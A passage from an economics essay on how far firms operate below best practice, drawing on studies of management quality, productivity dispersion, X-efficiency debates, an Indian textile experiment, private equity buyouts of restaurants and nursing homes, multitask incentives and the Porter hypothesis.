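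The 17.4% figure probably overstates the difference in waste. Better-managed firms used fewer materials, but they used more capital and more skilled labor, so they may have saved some of the energy by replacing it with other inputs. The productivity figure accounts for those inputs and is much smaller.

Bloom and colleagues suggest why a badly managed firm would waste energy as well as other things. An energy-saving project may cost the maintenance department money while operations gets the benefits, and junior managers' targets may not include energy. A firm that regularly examines its results is more likely to notice these problems. Consistent with this, the link between management and energy use was strongest for practices such as reviewing performance and acting on failures, while merely tracking performance showed no significant link. But a firm pays for its energy, so even a manager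 who cares only about profit has a reason to save it. We can therefore infer less from this result about pollution that a firm can emit for free.

### Deaths and waiting lists in hospitals

Hospital studies come closer to measuring the goods that people want for their own sake. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Business?*, used a similar survey in nine countries. Hospitals that scored one standard deviation higher on management had heart-attack death rates 0.188 standard deviations lower on average. The estimate stayed between 0.188 and 0.223 when they controlled for hospital size, ownership, local incomes and other factors. The relationship is consistent but modest, and leaves most of the variation in death rates unexplained.

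*The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2010) found that, among 100 English hospitals, those with higher management scores had fewer deaths after emergency surgery, shorter waiting lists, fewer infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA, and fewer staff who wanted to leave. They also had better operating margins, which mostly reflect lower costs because English hospitals receive a fixed national price for each type of case. The scores were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.53 between two independent interviews at the same hospital. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

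Other studies found that better management went with better results on some goods but not others. McConnell, Lindrooth and colleagues studied heart-attack care in the United States in *Management practices and the quality of care in cardiac units*. According to a 2013 NEJM interview with McConnell, better management went with lower mortality and better care processes, but not with fewer readmissions within 30 days, possibly because units that save more patients send home more frail ones. A Chinese study, *How Does Management Matter for Hospital Performance?*, tested 13 outcomes and found that better management went with significantly better results on four. A management score one standard deviation higher went with heart-attack mortality 0.56 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.11) and a complication rate after bypass surgery 2.02 points lower. The other nine outcomes,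 including deaths from heart failure, showed no significant relationship with management.

### Waste under central planning

The largest differences are between whole economies. In the 1980s, sulfur dioxide in East Germany's industrial area around Leipzig and Halle averaged over 400 micrograms per cubic metre, about four times the level in West Germany's Ruhr, according to the German Environment Agency's *30 years of unified Germany* (2020). East Germans didn't get higher living standards in return. Across the former Soviet bloc, *The energy intensity of transition countries* (2004) found that most countries still used several times as much energy per unit of output as Western ones, even after improvements in the 1990s.

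Vladimir Sobell argues that the planned system itself produced this inefficiency. East European industry used much more fuel and raw material per unit of production than Western industry, and because the state was both the polluter and the protector of the environment, it had little incentive to put the environment ahead of output. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Free market system said to be more efficient than state planning*, reported that the gap widened between 1970 and 1983, as energy use per unit of output rose in the Soviet Union, Bulgaria and Romania but fell in Western Europe.

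Some of the gap came from what these economies made rather than how badly they made it. East European governments had favored heavy industry over services and consumer goods, according to a United Nations University publication, and making steel takes a lot of energy even in efficient steelworks. In a thesis on Czechoslovakia, Hana Nielsen argues that the country's energy use before the Second World War closely resembled that of the coal-rich West, and that the later increase was temporary and "far less of a systematic failure" than most accounts suggest.

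Events after 1989 support the view that much of the energy use was waste, though they don't show how much. *The energy intensity of transition countries* identifies higher energy prices and the restructuring of enterprises as the two main causes of improvement. Zhang (2013), in *The Energy Transition of the Transition Economies*, found that energy use per unit of manufacturing output fell by 35% between 1998 and 2008 across 28 countries, and fell fastest in the least efficient ones. Some of this fall probably came from a shift in the frontier, since factories also got new Western equipment.

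The fall in pollution is harder to interpret. Vukina, Beghin and Solakoglu (1999), in *Transition to Markets and the Environment*, studied 12 former planned economies and found that manufacturing pollution fell mainly because manufacturing nearly collapsed, so this was not a Pareto improvement. Without reliable emissions statistics, they estimated pollution from each country's mix of industries and American pollution rates for 1987. This method cannot detect a factory becoming cleaner. They did have direct data on energy, and market reforms were associated with lower energy use per dollar of value added.

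### Common causes

A correlation between good management and good results could come from something that improves both. Rich hospitals can afford better managers and better equipment. *Are hospital management practices associated with enhanced quality of care* found that neonatal units in Malawian hospitals with above-median management scores were 76% full on average, compared with 95% in the others. Less crowded wards might have lower death rates under any manager, and might also give managers more time for the practices that earn high scores. Staff quality could also affect both management and results. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues found higher scores and lower death rates in hospitals near universities that teach both medicine and business, but they could not show that the universities caused either.

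The English study partly avoided this problem. Governments avoid closing hospitals in closely contested electoral districts, so those areas keep more hospitals for reasons largely unrelated to the hospitals' quality. The published version, *The impact of competition on management quality* (2015), used this variation to estimate that an additional rival hospital raises management quality by 0.4 standard deviations and survival from emergency heart attacks by 9.7%. This is better evidence that two goods can improve together, but it shows the effect of competition, which may save lives in ways other than by improving management. To isolate the effect of management, researchers would have to change it directly in randomly chosen organizations, as Bloom and others did in Indian textile factories.

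### When the pressure on one good rises

Even if a correlation between two goods had no common causes behind it, it would not predict what happens when someone starts pushing for one of them. In the town where meals and cleaning have a correlation of 0.35, suppose every owner begins to judge the manager on meals alone. Each manager responds by moving a tenth of the kitchen's useful hours from cleaning to meals. Average cleaning falls from 5 hours to 4, and every kitchen gets dirtier. Yet the correlation across kitchens falls only from 0.35 to 0.32, because the kitchens with more useful hours still do more of both. If the managers had cut waste instead, they could have increased meals by the same amount without reducing cleaning. The owners could not have known from data collected before the change which response to expect.

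An experiment with the plant *Brassica rapa* may have uncovered a hidden trade-off of this kind. In the original population, genes for taller plants tended to go with larger reproductive organs. When researchers bred plants for height, it changed less than they expected from the population's genetic variation, especially in the line they bred to be short. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* suggests that height and reproductive organs were already competing for resources, but that this was hidden because some plants could acquire more resources than others.

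## Factories: how far most producers are from best practice

In the average American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top in productivity makes almost twice as much as one near the bottom with the same measured inputs. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how much of this gap is slack that the weaker plants could eliminate by copying the better ones. An experiment in Indian textile plants closed only a small part of the gap.

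The near-doubling comes from the economist Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), which compares plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of total factor productivity. The ratio averages 1.92 across narrowly defined industries. If the 90th-percentile plant were on the frontier, the 10th-percentile plant would have a Farrell score of 0.52. In China and India the average ratio is over 5.

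In the average US industry in 2021, the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as the plant at the 25th (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). The same data imply a ratio of about 1.7 for total factor productivity.

### How economists build these figures

The Bureau divides each plant's inflation-adjusted revenue by its hours worked or by an index of all its inputs. It then takes the natural logarithm and subtracts the industry's average, so that each plant is compared with others in its industry. Raising *e* to the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles gives the ratio of productivity at those percentiles. In 2021 the gap averaged 0.954 for output per hour and 0.532 for total factor productivity across 86 industries. These gaps correspond to ratios of about 2.6 and 1.7.

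Total factor productivity is output divided by a weighted product of the inputs:

*A* = *Y* / (*K*^*a* × *L*^*b* × *M*^*c*),

where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labor and *M* materials. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%, and researchers often estimate it from the input's share of costs. Suppose the exponents are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and one plant has the same workforce as another but twice the machinery, twice the materials and twice the output. Its output per hour is twice as high, but its total factor productivity is only 1.23 times as high. Differences of this sort help explain why the gap in output per hour is so much wider.

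Because *A* is the part of output that measured inputs don't explain, it includes the effects of every unmeasured input. A plant with more skilled workers or better software will look efficient even if a rival could match it only by paying for the same things. According to the Bureau, size, age and location don't account for most of the spread, but those are only the easiest characteristics to record.

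Some of the gap is also temporary. In the studies Syverson reviews, a plant keeps, on average, 60% to 80% of its productivity lead from one year to the next. A ratio of 1.92 would shrink to between 1.5 and 1.7 a year later. Good luck and recording errors can produce a lead that fades this way, and a weaker plant could not copy either of them.

### Prices mixed with efficiency

Most surveys record what a plant earned and not how many items it made. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, write the resulting problem, in logarithms, as

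revenue productivity = price + physical productivity.

Suppose two bakeries use identical inputs, but one bakes 1,000 loaves and sells them at €2, while the other bakes 1,300 and sells them at €1.70. The second makes 30% more bread but earns only 10.5% more revenue, so the usual measure, which is based on revenue, misses most of its advantage. If the first bakery had no competitors nearby and could charge €2.60, it would look more efficient than the second.

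Syverson reports that, where researchers have data on quantities, physical productivity varies even more across plants than revenue productivity, because efficient plants tend to charge less. Price differences therefore make it hard to tell which plants are wasteful, but they don't account for the spread in productivity. Measuring output by quantity, however, makes a plant that produces fewer, better items look inefficient.

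Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, who produced the Chinese and Indian figures, instead attribute the spread in revenue productivity to taxes and other distortions. In their model, plants grow until an extra unit of input earns the same everywhere, so without distortions every plant would have the same revenue productivity. A plant that loses 20% of its revenue to a tax stops growing sooner, and its measured productivity is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times that of an untaxed plant with the same methods. The waste then comes from how the economy divides resources among plants, and no manager can remove it. Foster and colleagues question this interpretation because plants that score high on the measure also grow faster and survive more often, as they would if they were simply better.

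### Leibenstein, Stigler and the meaning of waste

Harvey Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that economists were concentrating on the wrong kind of inefficiency: misallocation, in which monopolies or tariffs lead an economy to make too little of one product and too much of another. Their estimates of the resulting loss were tiny, such as 0.07% of national income for American monopolies.

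Leibenstein used deliberately large numbers to show that monopoly pricing can do much less damage than wasted inputs. Suppose monopolies produce half of national output, charge 20% too much and therefore sell 30% less. The loss arises only on the missing sales and averages half the price gap on each, so it is ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 × ½, or 1.5% of output. If the same firms instead wasted a fifth of their inputs, the waste would affect everything they made and use up a tenth of the economy's resources. Leibenstein called a firm's success in avoiding such waste X-efficiency.

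Leibenstein took his evidence from consultants and aid missions. For many years, workers at one Egyptian oil refinery produced nearly twice as much as workers at another less than half a mile away, until new managers began to improve the weaker refinery with the same workforce. Advisers from the International Labour Organization often cut unit costs by more than a quarter without new capital, mostly by rearranging the plant, handling materials better or changing work methods. When the advisers returned to some plants in India and Pakistan, managers had gone back to the old methods. Leibenstein admitted that his evidence was "spotty" and that the firms might not be typical.

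He gave three reasons why the same inputs can yield different outputs. Employment contracts leave much of the effort unspecified, nobody fully knows what a given set of inputs can produce, and firms cannot buy some inputs, such as management knowledge, on an open market. When competition is weak, managers and workers accept lower output in return for less pressure and better relations with one another.

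That last point left him open to an objection from George Stigler, a Chicago economist. In 1976 Stigler argued that people who work less hard are producing something else they want, such as leisure, so making them work harder changes the mix of goods without raising efficiency. He treated other differences between firms as differences in knowledge or some other input. According to *Waste* (Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken, 2023), Stigler held that every producer is on its own frontier and that waste is error, which economics could not usefully study without a theory of error.

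Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, replied that inefficiency arises because contracts leave people free to choose how hard they work and people do not always maximize, not because of ignorance or mistakes. Most economists sided with Stigler, though Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, attributes this to Stigler's "brilliance and bluster" and considers Leibenstein's reply well reasoned. Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, concludes that the two men were mostly talking at cross purposes.

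Stigler was right to count an easier working day as a good, like the cooks' rest in the kitchen. But his argument can explain away any evidence of waste, because any shortfall can be attributed to some unmeasured input or unstated aim. Rearranging a workshop so that nobody has to carry parts across it twice would save effort and raise output, and it is hard to see what anyone would give up apart from the trouble of working out the new layout.

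Later studies produced many more scores without resolving this. In *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, Frantz (2018) counts about 300 studies and puts the average firm at 0.8 of the frontier. Frantz advocates the theory, and most of the studies he describes concern banks and insurers. Average scores also vary widely between studies, from 0.5 to 0.97 for Chinese financial firms. A low score could reflect waste, missing inputs or other aims. To separate these explanations, researchers had to change how firms worked and see what happened.

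### An experiment in Indian textile plants

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, ran an experiment with 17 firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai. They chose at random which firms' plants would get full support from an international consulting company. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in each plant. They then spent another four months in the treatment plants, helping managers introduce practices from a list of 38, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and keeping track of yarn stocks. The control plants received only the diagnosis. Random assignment rules out the common causes that could explain the survey results.

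Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year relative to the control plants. Output rose by 9.4%, according to Innovation Growth Lab's trial database. Since productivity rose by more than output, the plants must also have used fewer inputs. Quality defects fell by 43% and inventory by 21.7% according to the published article, but by about a third and a sixth according to the Lab's summary. Within three years the treated firms had also opened more plants.

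The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few firms, and Bloom and colleagues' 2011 draft had estimated it at 11%. But it was large enough to matter to the owners. PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in poor countries, reports that the advice would have cost about $250,000 per firm and raised annual profits by about $325,000, so even at full price it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

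Bloom and colleagues conclude that the owners had missed these profits mainly because they lacked information. The owners had never heard of some practices and didn't believe others would be profitable. This fits Stigler's talk of ignorance and mistakes better than Leibenstein's account of people avoiding effort. Whether the plants had slack depends on what knowledge we count as available to them. If we count only what the owners knew, the gains were out of reach until the consultants shifted the frontier. The plants were well inside the frontier all along if we also count what anyone could learn by hiring a consultant. This second view is more useful for predicting what a stronger optimizer would do, because such an optimizer would find and test unfamiliar methods.

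Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues revisited the plants nine years after the experiment began (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The original treatment plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but they still used significantly more than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. Managers most often blamed the losses on staff turnover and directors' lack of time. Good management therefore takes continuing effort that the productivity figures omit, which supports Stigler's point about unmeasured inputs. That effort seems unlikely to cancel the gain, since owners kept about half the practices without anyone paying them to.

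Cloth quality, output, inventories and profits improved together, as one would expect in a plant with slack. The main results did not cover pay, hours, accidents, noise or dust, so we can't tell from the experiment whether better maintenance made the looms safer or closer monitoring made the work more stressful.

Some workers may have been made worse off. Innovation Growth Lab reports that by the time of the follow-up, plants with full support had cut their workforce by about a quarter and had 26.7% more looms per employee. A plant that needs fewer people to run its looms has become more productive, and the workers who left may have done useful work for other employers. But the change was a Pareto improvement only if those workers found jobs at least as good, and an owner who measures profit has no reason to find out whether they did.

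### What competition does to slack

Leibenstein expected competition to force out waste. Syverson (2003) tested a version of this idea in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*. When customers can easily switch suppliers, a high-cost plant loses them and may have to close. Among American manufacturing plants, he found that industries with easier switching had a narrower spread of productivity and a higher median.

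This pattern can occur without any plant improving. If an industry has five plants with productivities of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and the worst two close, the median rises from 8 to 9 even though the other three work as before. Resources then move from worse plants to better ones, which removes slack from the industry, but the owners and workers of the closed plants may be worse off.

Other evidence suggests that pressure also changes how firms work. Frantz cites a study of Spanish banks whose average efficiency rose from 0.53 to 0.79 between 1985 and 1995, during deregulation. Comparisons over time cannot rule out other causes, but the English hospital study, which isolated competition better, supports the same conclusion. If Leibenstein was right about motives, such pressure removes both waste that benefits nobody and the easier working life that managers and workers had enjoyed.

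Competition had much less effect on the Indian textile firms. A well-run firm could have taken its rivals' customers, but Bloom and colleagues found that a shortage of managerial time limited its growth. Owners trusted few people outside their families to run a plant, so well-run firms expanded too little to drive badly managed ones out of business.

The spread has also widened in the United States since 1987. The table shows ratios between the 75th and 25th percentiles, calculated from the Bureau's average gaps.

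| Measure | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, all plants counted equally | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Output per hour, weighted by hours worked | 2.13 | 2.55 |
| Total factor productivity, all plants counted equally | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| Total factor productivity, weighted by inputs | 1.58 | 1.63 |

The spread between plants has grown mostly in output per hour. When plants are weighted by size, the spread of total factor productivity has hardly changed, so some plants may have pulled ahead mainly by using more machinery or purchased parts per worker. If so, the wider spread in output per hour is weak evidence of waste.

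The Bureau doesn't explain the increase. Weaker competition could have let poor plants survive, or the best plants could have adopted new technology faster than others could follow, which would create slack even if no plant got worse. The Bureau subtracts each industry's average, so its measure of the spread can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Total factor productivity grew by 23% between 1987 and 2021 in beverages, the Bureau's example of an industry with a wide spread, but by less than 2% in vehicle bodies and trailers, where the spread is narrow. This fits the technology explanation, but it is only one pair of industries, and the spread in beverages was smaller at the end of the period than at the start.

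### How much of the gap could be recovered

A plant at the 10th percentile of productivity probably cannot come close to doubling its output just by copying the methods of one at the 90th. Bloom and Lemos, reviewing a decade of management surveys, estimate that management practices account for about a quarter of the productivity gaps within and between countries. A quarter of the gap Syverson found between such plants, measured in logarithms, corresponds to about 18% more output from the same inputs. That is an upper estimate of the gain from better management alone if plants with good practices also tend to have more skilled staff or other advantages.

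The Indian gain of 17% is almost the same size, but the initial gap was much wider. The ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 5, so a 17% increase closes less than a tenth of the gap in logarithms. The experiment doesn't set an upper limit on the slack, because five months of advice surely left some waste in place and the best Indian plants may have been wasteful too. But it shows that a well-funded attempt to find slack, in firms chosen from a country with an unusually wide spread, recovered far less than one would expect from the raw figures.

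A reasonable guess is that a plant well behind the leaders has slack worth 10% to 20% of its output, or less if some of the savings would make workers worse off. An owner who demanded 50% more output from such a plant, without adding machinery or staff, would probably use up that slack and have to get the remainder by cutting something else, such as maintenance, quality or workers' rest.

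## Restaurants and nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity firms usually demand more from a business than its previous owners did. A firm raises money from investors, buys a company largely with debt that the company must repay, and typically sells it within three to seven years. In the United States, restaurants became cleaner after such buyouts, but nursing homes had more deaths. The most likely reason is that a dirty restaurant loses customers, whereas a nursing home receives the same daily fee whether its care is good or bad.

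### Cleaner restaurants

*The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2016) used surprise health inspections to see how restaurants changed after a buyout. Violations fell steadily compared with those at competitors in the same neighborhood, and were down 25% after four years, according to Bernstein's summary of the article. Most of the improvement was in "critical" violations, such as keeping food at the wrong temperature, which can make people ill.

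To test whether private equity firms had simply picked chains that were about to improve anyway, Bernstein and Sheen compared outlets that chains run themselves with outlets they license to independent owners, called franchisees. Both have the same brand, menu and advertising, so a chain with good prospects should improve in both, but a new owner can give orders only in the company-run outlets. In the 2014 draft of the study, which covers 94 acquired chains in Florida, critical violations fell by about 0.54 per inspection in company-run outlets, from an average of roughly 4. They fell by 0.22 in franchised outlets, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Neither group was improving before the buyout. Some other event at the time of the buyout could have affected only the company-run outlets, but it is hard to think of one.

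The restaurants became cleaner with about 3% fewer employees. Menu prices also fell by about 4%, though the evidence for this is weaker. Hygiene improved while costs fell, which points to slack. Deals led by partners with restaurant experience produced larger improvements, so the new owners probably knew better methods, as the consultants in the Indian textile plants did. But the data don't cover pay or workload, so some of the improvement may have come from people working harder.

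An owner who cares only about profit also has a reason to keep kitchens clean. In the 2014 draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in an outlet's critical violations was associated with an almost 15% higher likelihood that it closed the following year.

### More deaths in nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that going to a nursing home owned by private equity increased mortality by 11% among short-stay patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. In the August 2023 revision of the working paper, which covers 1,674 acquired homes and 4.2 million patients, this amounts to about 2 extra deaths per 100 patients during the stay or the 90 days after it. All the homes were run for profit, so the figure measures the effect of private equity and not of the profit motive in general.

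Comparing deaths before and after each buyout would be misleading because the homes began to admit healthier patients, with less dementia and less need for daily help. Even after adjusting for patients' recorded illnesses, that comparison shows an increase of only 0.3 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, something that affects which home a patient enters but doesn't otherwise affect her survival.

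They used distance, measured for each patient as the distance to the nearest private equity home minus the distance to the nearest other home. Older people tend to enter a nearby home, so being 5 miles closer to a private equity home on this measure raised the probability of entering one by 2.6 percentage points. If those homes increase mortality by 2 percentage points, the death rate among the closer patients should be about 0.05 points higher (0.026 × 2). The method reverses this calculation, estimating the effect on mortality from the observed difference in death rates. Such differences are so small that detecting them takes millions of patients.

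Patients who lived closer to private equity homes were nearly identical to the others in age, sex and illness, which makes the method credible. But it corrects only for which patients went to which home. Private equity firms chose the homes they bought, and buyouts of other homes might have had different effects. The 11% figure describes patients who go to a home because it is near. An extension of the method, which needs stronger assumptions, gave a similar average for all patients and suggested that some benefit slightly.

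The changes in staffing help explain the deaths. After a buyout, nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient, while registered nurses worked about 10% more. Regulators watch registered nurse staffing closely because a home needs these nurses to qualify for Medicare payments. They have more trouble noticing when patients get less help walking or using the toilet. Mortality rose by 14% among lower-risk patients and 8% among higher-risk ones, which would make sense if basic care got worse and skilled nursing did not.

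The amount billed per stay rose by 8%. The homes also extended some stays that would otherwise have been very short, and Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days.

### Mixed results in hospitals

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought with 259 similar ones. Falls, infections and other complications that patients acquire in hospital rose by 25.4% at the acquired hospitals, or 4.6 per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes into large veins, rose by 37.7% even though these hospitals inserted fewer lines. Mortality within 30 days of leaving hospital did not change relative to the other hospitals.

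Two years later, Kannan, Song and others reported that deaths in emergency departments rose after private equity firms bought the hospitals. The increase was seven deaths per 10,000 visits, from a baseline of 52, according to Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. The hospitals had cut emergency-department salaries by 18%. They made similar cuts in intensive care, but mortality there did not differ significantly from that at other hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*.

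Other studies found no increase in deaths. One of them, *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, Sevilir and Kim, 2023), followed hospitals for up to eight years after a buyout and found no increase in readmissions either. The number of nurses, pharmacists and doctors fell and then recovered, while the number of administrators stayed about 20% below its original level. Patient satisfaction also fell, so some of the administrative jobs that look like slack may have included work that patients valued. Satisfaction fell about as much in hospitals bought by other for-profit companies.

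*Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* reports that 30-day mortality among heart-attack patients was 1.4 percentage points lower after buyouts, though Kannan and colleagues suspect that the hospitals were admitting healthier patients. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions. An earlier study of Ohio nursing homes, which Gupta and colleagues discuss, used a similar distance method and found little sign of worse care, but it covered long-stay residents and did not examine deaths.

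Private equity ownership therefore doesn't always harm patients. Cutting bedside staff seems more dangerous than cutting administrators, although the intensive-care result doesn't fit this pattern.

### How pay for one task affects another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how rewarding one part of a job can harm another. If a factory pays workers for each item they make and can't easily measure quality, the workers may make more items and take less care over each. The employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if workers would respond strongly to a bonus.

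Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, derive the result in a few lines. A worker puts effort *e*₁ into a measured task and *e*₂ into an unmeasured one. She earns *α* for each unit of *e*₁, and the effort costs her *C*(*e*₁, *e*₂). Even with no bonus she does some of both, perhaps out of loyalty or to avoid boredom. She chooses the efforts that maximize *αe*₁ − *C*, so at her best choice

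*C*₁ = *α* and *C*₂ = 0,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of a little more effort on each task. If *α* rises, *e*₁ rises too, because *C* is strictly convex, which roughly means that extra effort becomes steadily more costly. The second condition must still hold after the change, so

*C*₁₂ d*e*₁ + *C*₂₂ d*e*₂ = 0, and therefore d*e*₂/d*e*₁ = −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

*C*₂₂ is positive because each additional unit of effort on a task is more tiring than the last. Whether effort on the unmeasured task, *e*₂, rises or falls therefore depends on the sign of *C*₁₂. If working harder on the measured task makes the other one more tiring, *C*₁₂ is positive and *e*₂ falls. If the tasks are complements, so that effort on one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and *e*₂ rises.

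For example, suppose a cook puts 5 units of effort into meals and 5 into cleaning. Her cost is ½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*, where *x* and *y* are the changes from those levels and *k* is *C*₁₂. The owner then offers a bonus of 3 per unit of effort on meals. If *k* is 0.5, effort on meals rises to 9 and effort on cleaning falls to 3. If *k* is −0.5, perhaps because a clean kitchen is quicker to cook in, effort on meals again rises to 9, but effort on cleaning rises to 7.

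The cook could have done more of both tasks before the bonus, so an owner who looked only at meals and cleaning would have seen slack. But if her ease counts as a good, as Stigler thought it should, she was already on the frontier. When the tasks compete, even the smallest bonus reduces her cleaning.

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that a private contractor who keeps the savings may cut costs even when the harm exceeds the saving, because a contract can't specify every aspect of quality. Suppose that, for each resident, dropping a nightly check saves a nursing home $10 and does $15 of harm. If the fee stays the same, the owner gains by dropping the check. A salaried public manager, who keeps none of the saving, has less reason to drop it, but also less reason to look for harmless savings.

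These theories explain much of the difference between restaurants and nursing homes. Diners can go elsewhere, so a restaurant's profit depends partly on hygiene. Nursing homes get about three quarters of their revenue from the government, in daily payments that don't depend on quality, and patients respond little to published quality ratings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that earlier owners may have felt bound by an unwritten promise to provide decent care in return for public money. A new owner with large debts and plans to sell within a few years has less reason to keep that promise.

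Franchisees keep the profits of their own outlets, yet their restaurants improved less than the company-run ones, so strong incentives alone don't explain the results. Part of the benefit of a clean outlet goes to other outlets with the same brand, so a franchisee has less reason to pay for it than the chain does.

### Piece rates and defects in Chinese factories

Hong and colleagues tested the multitask model with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. The firms inspected quality lightly and could not trace a defect to the worker responsible. During some periods, workers could earn a quantity bonus worth about 40% of base pay. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and recorded who had made it.

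The bonus raised output per hour by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Almost all of both increases came from workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each item, increased output by only 3.7%, and their defect rate did not rise significantly. The 2018 article also reports a significant trade-off only for workers on flat wages.

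Hong and colleagues infer that the flat-wage workers had been far from their personal limits and the piece-rate workers near theirs. So quality fell most among the workers with the most room to produce more, which is evidence against the idea that an omitted good is safe until the slack runs out. It doesn't show that quality is safe near the limit, because the piece-rate workers hardly changed what they did. If their defects had risen as much relative to output as the flat-wage workers' did, the increase would have been only about 12%, which a small experiment could easily miss.

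The result also depends on quality being hard to observe. Two of the same researchers had run an earlier experiment at one of these factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity had not made quality worse. In a well-known American study, windshield installers had to redo faulty work at their own expense, which made it unprofitable to work fast but carelessly.

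### Did nursing homes have less slack?

Another possible explanation is that restaurants had waste to remove and nursing homes did not. Nursing homes typically have profit margins of 1% to 2%, so an owner with new debts might have had little to cut except care.

A thin margin is weak evidence that a business has little slack, because a business that wastes a lot can also have a thin margin. Private equity firms tended to buy nursing homes with low quality ratings, which might suggest bad management and plenty of slack. But those homes also had fewer staff hours per resident, so they may have had less slack in staffing than other homes. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Bernstein and Sheen estimated how much slack the businesses had before the buyouts.

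Nurse costs fell by only 2% to 2.5%, which makes it less plausible that the homes had no slack. If a badly run nursing home has anything like the 10% to 20% of slack that seems likely in a weak factory, a capable owner could have saved 2.5% without harming anyone. Yannelis, one of the researchers on the nursing-home study, also blames incentives, telling Quartz in *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that "the incentive structure is misaligned."

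Differences between local markets support him. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, which found that private equity buyouts increased nurse staffing where nursing homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. If a lack of slack caused the cuts, the homes with little competition should have had the least waste, but Leibenstein's theory and Syverson's factory data suggest that weaker competition leaves more waste. An easier explanation is that owners with nearby rivals risked losing patients if they cut too many nurses.

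## Environmental regulation that is said to raise profits

A company that can pollute for free has little reason to make clean air one of its goals. Governments give it a reason by limiting or taxing emissions, and economists long assumed that this would lower firms' profits. In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive. Some firms have saved money by complying, but large studies of heavy polluters mostly find that stricter rules make them less productive.

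### Weak, narrow and strong forms

Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, distinguish three forms of the Porter hypothesis. The weak form holds that well-designed regulation leads firms to innovate. The narrow form holds that flexible rules, such as a tax on emissions, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe particular equipment. The strong form holds that the innovation often saves firms more than the rules cost them.

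Only the strong form predicts a Pareto improvement in profit and clean air. A firm that spends $1 million inventing a better filter has innovated, as the weak form predicts, but it may still make less profit than before the rule.

### Why the strong form needs slack

Let *F* be the set of production plans open to a firm, and let π(*x*) be its profit from plan *x*. The firm picks the most profitable plan, *x*\*. A new rule then forbids some of the plans in *F*, and the firm picks *x*′ from the rest.

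1. Since *x*\* is the most profitable plan in *F*, π(*x*\*) ≥ π(*x*) for every *x* in *F*.
2. Since the rule only removes plans, *x*′ is also in *F*, so π(*x*\*) ≥ π(*x*′).

Economists call this a revealed-preference argument. The firm could have chosen *x*′ before the rule and didn't, so *x*′ cannot be more profitable.

Suppose a dye works earns $100,000 a year and emits 10 tons of waste. With a filter, it would earn $95,000 and emit 4 tons. With a redesigned process, it would earn $103,000 and emit 2 tons. An owner who knew all this and wanted only profit would already have redesigned the process. If she has never looked into it, a limit of 5 tons might prompt her to look and find the redesign, which would raise profit and cut waste. But she might instead buy the filter and lose $5,000 a year. If finding the new process takes more engineering time than the extra $3,000 a year is worth,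 she was right not to look.

The proof also assumes that the rule doesn't change the profit from each plan. This assumption can fail if the rule changes what rival firms do, so a firm can gain from a rule even if it could not have raised its profit on its own.

### Pollution as wasted material

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, accept that regulation raises costs for firms that have already minimized them, but deny that most firms have. Pollution often consists of materials that a firm bought, failed to use, and then has to pay to store and dispose of. Managers have limited attention, and many never measure what their plants discharge until a rule makes them. If the rule is strict enough, adding equipment at the end of the pipe may no longer suffice, so they have to reconsider the whole process.

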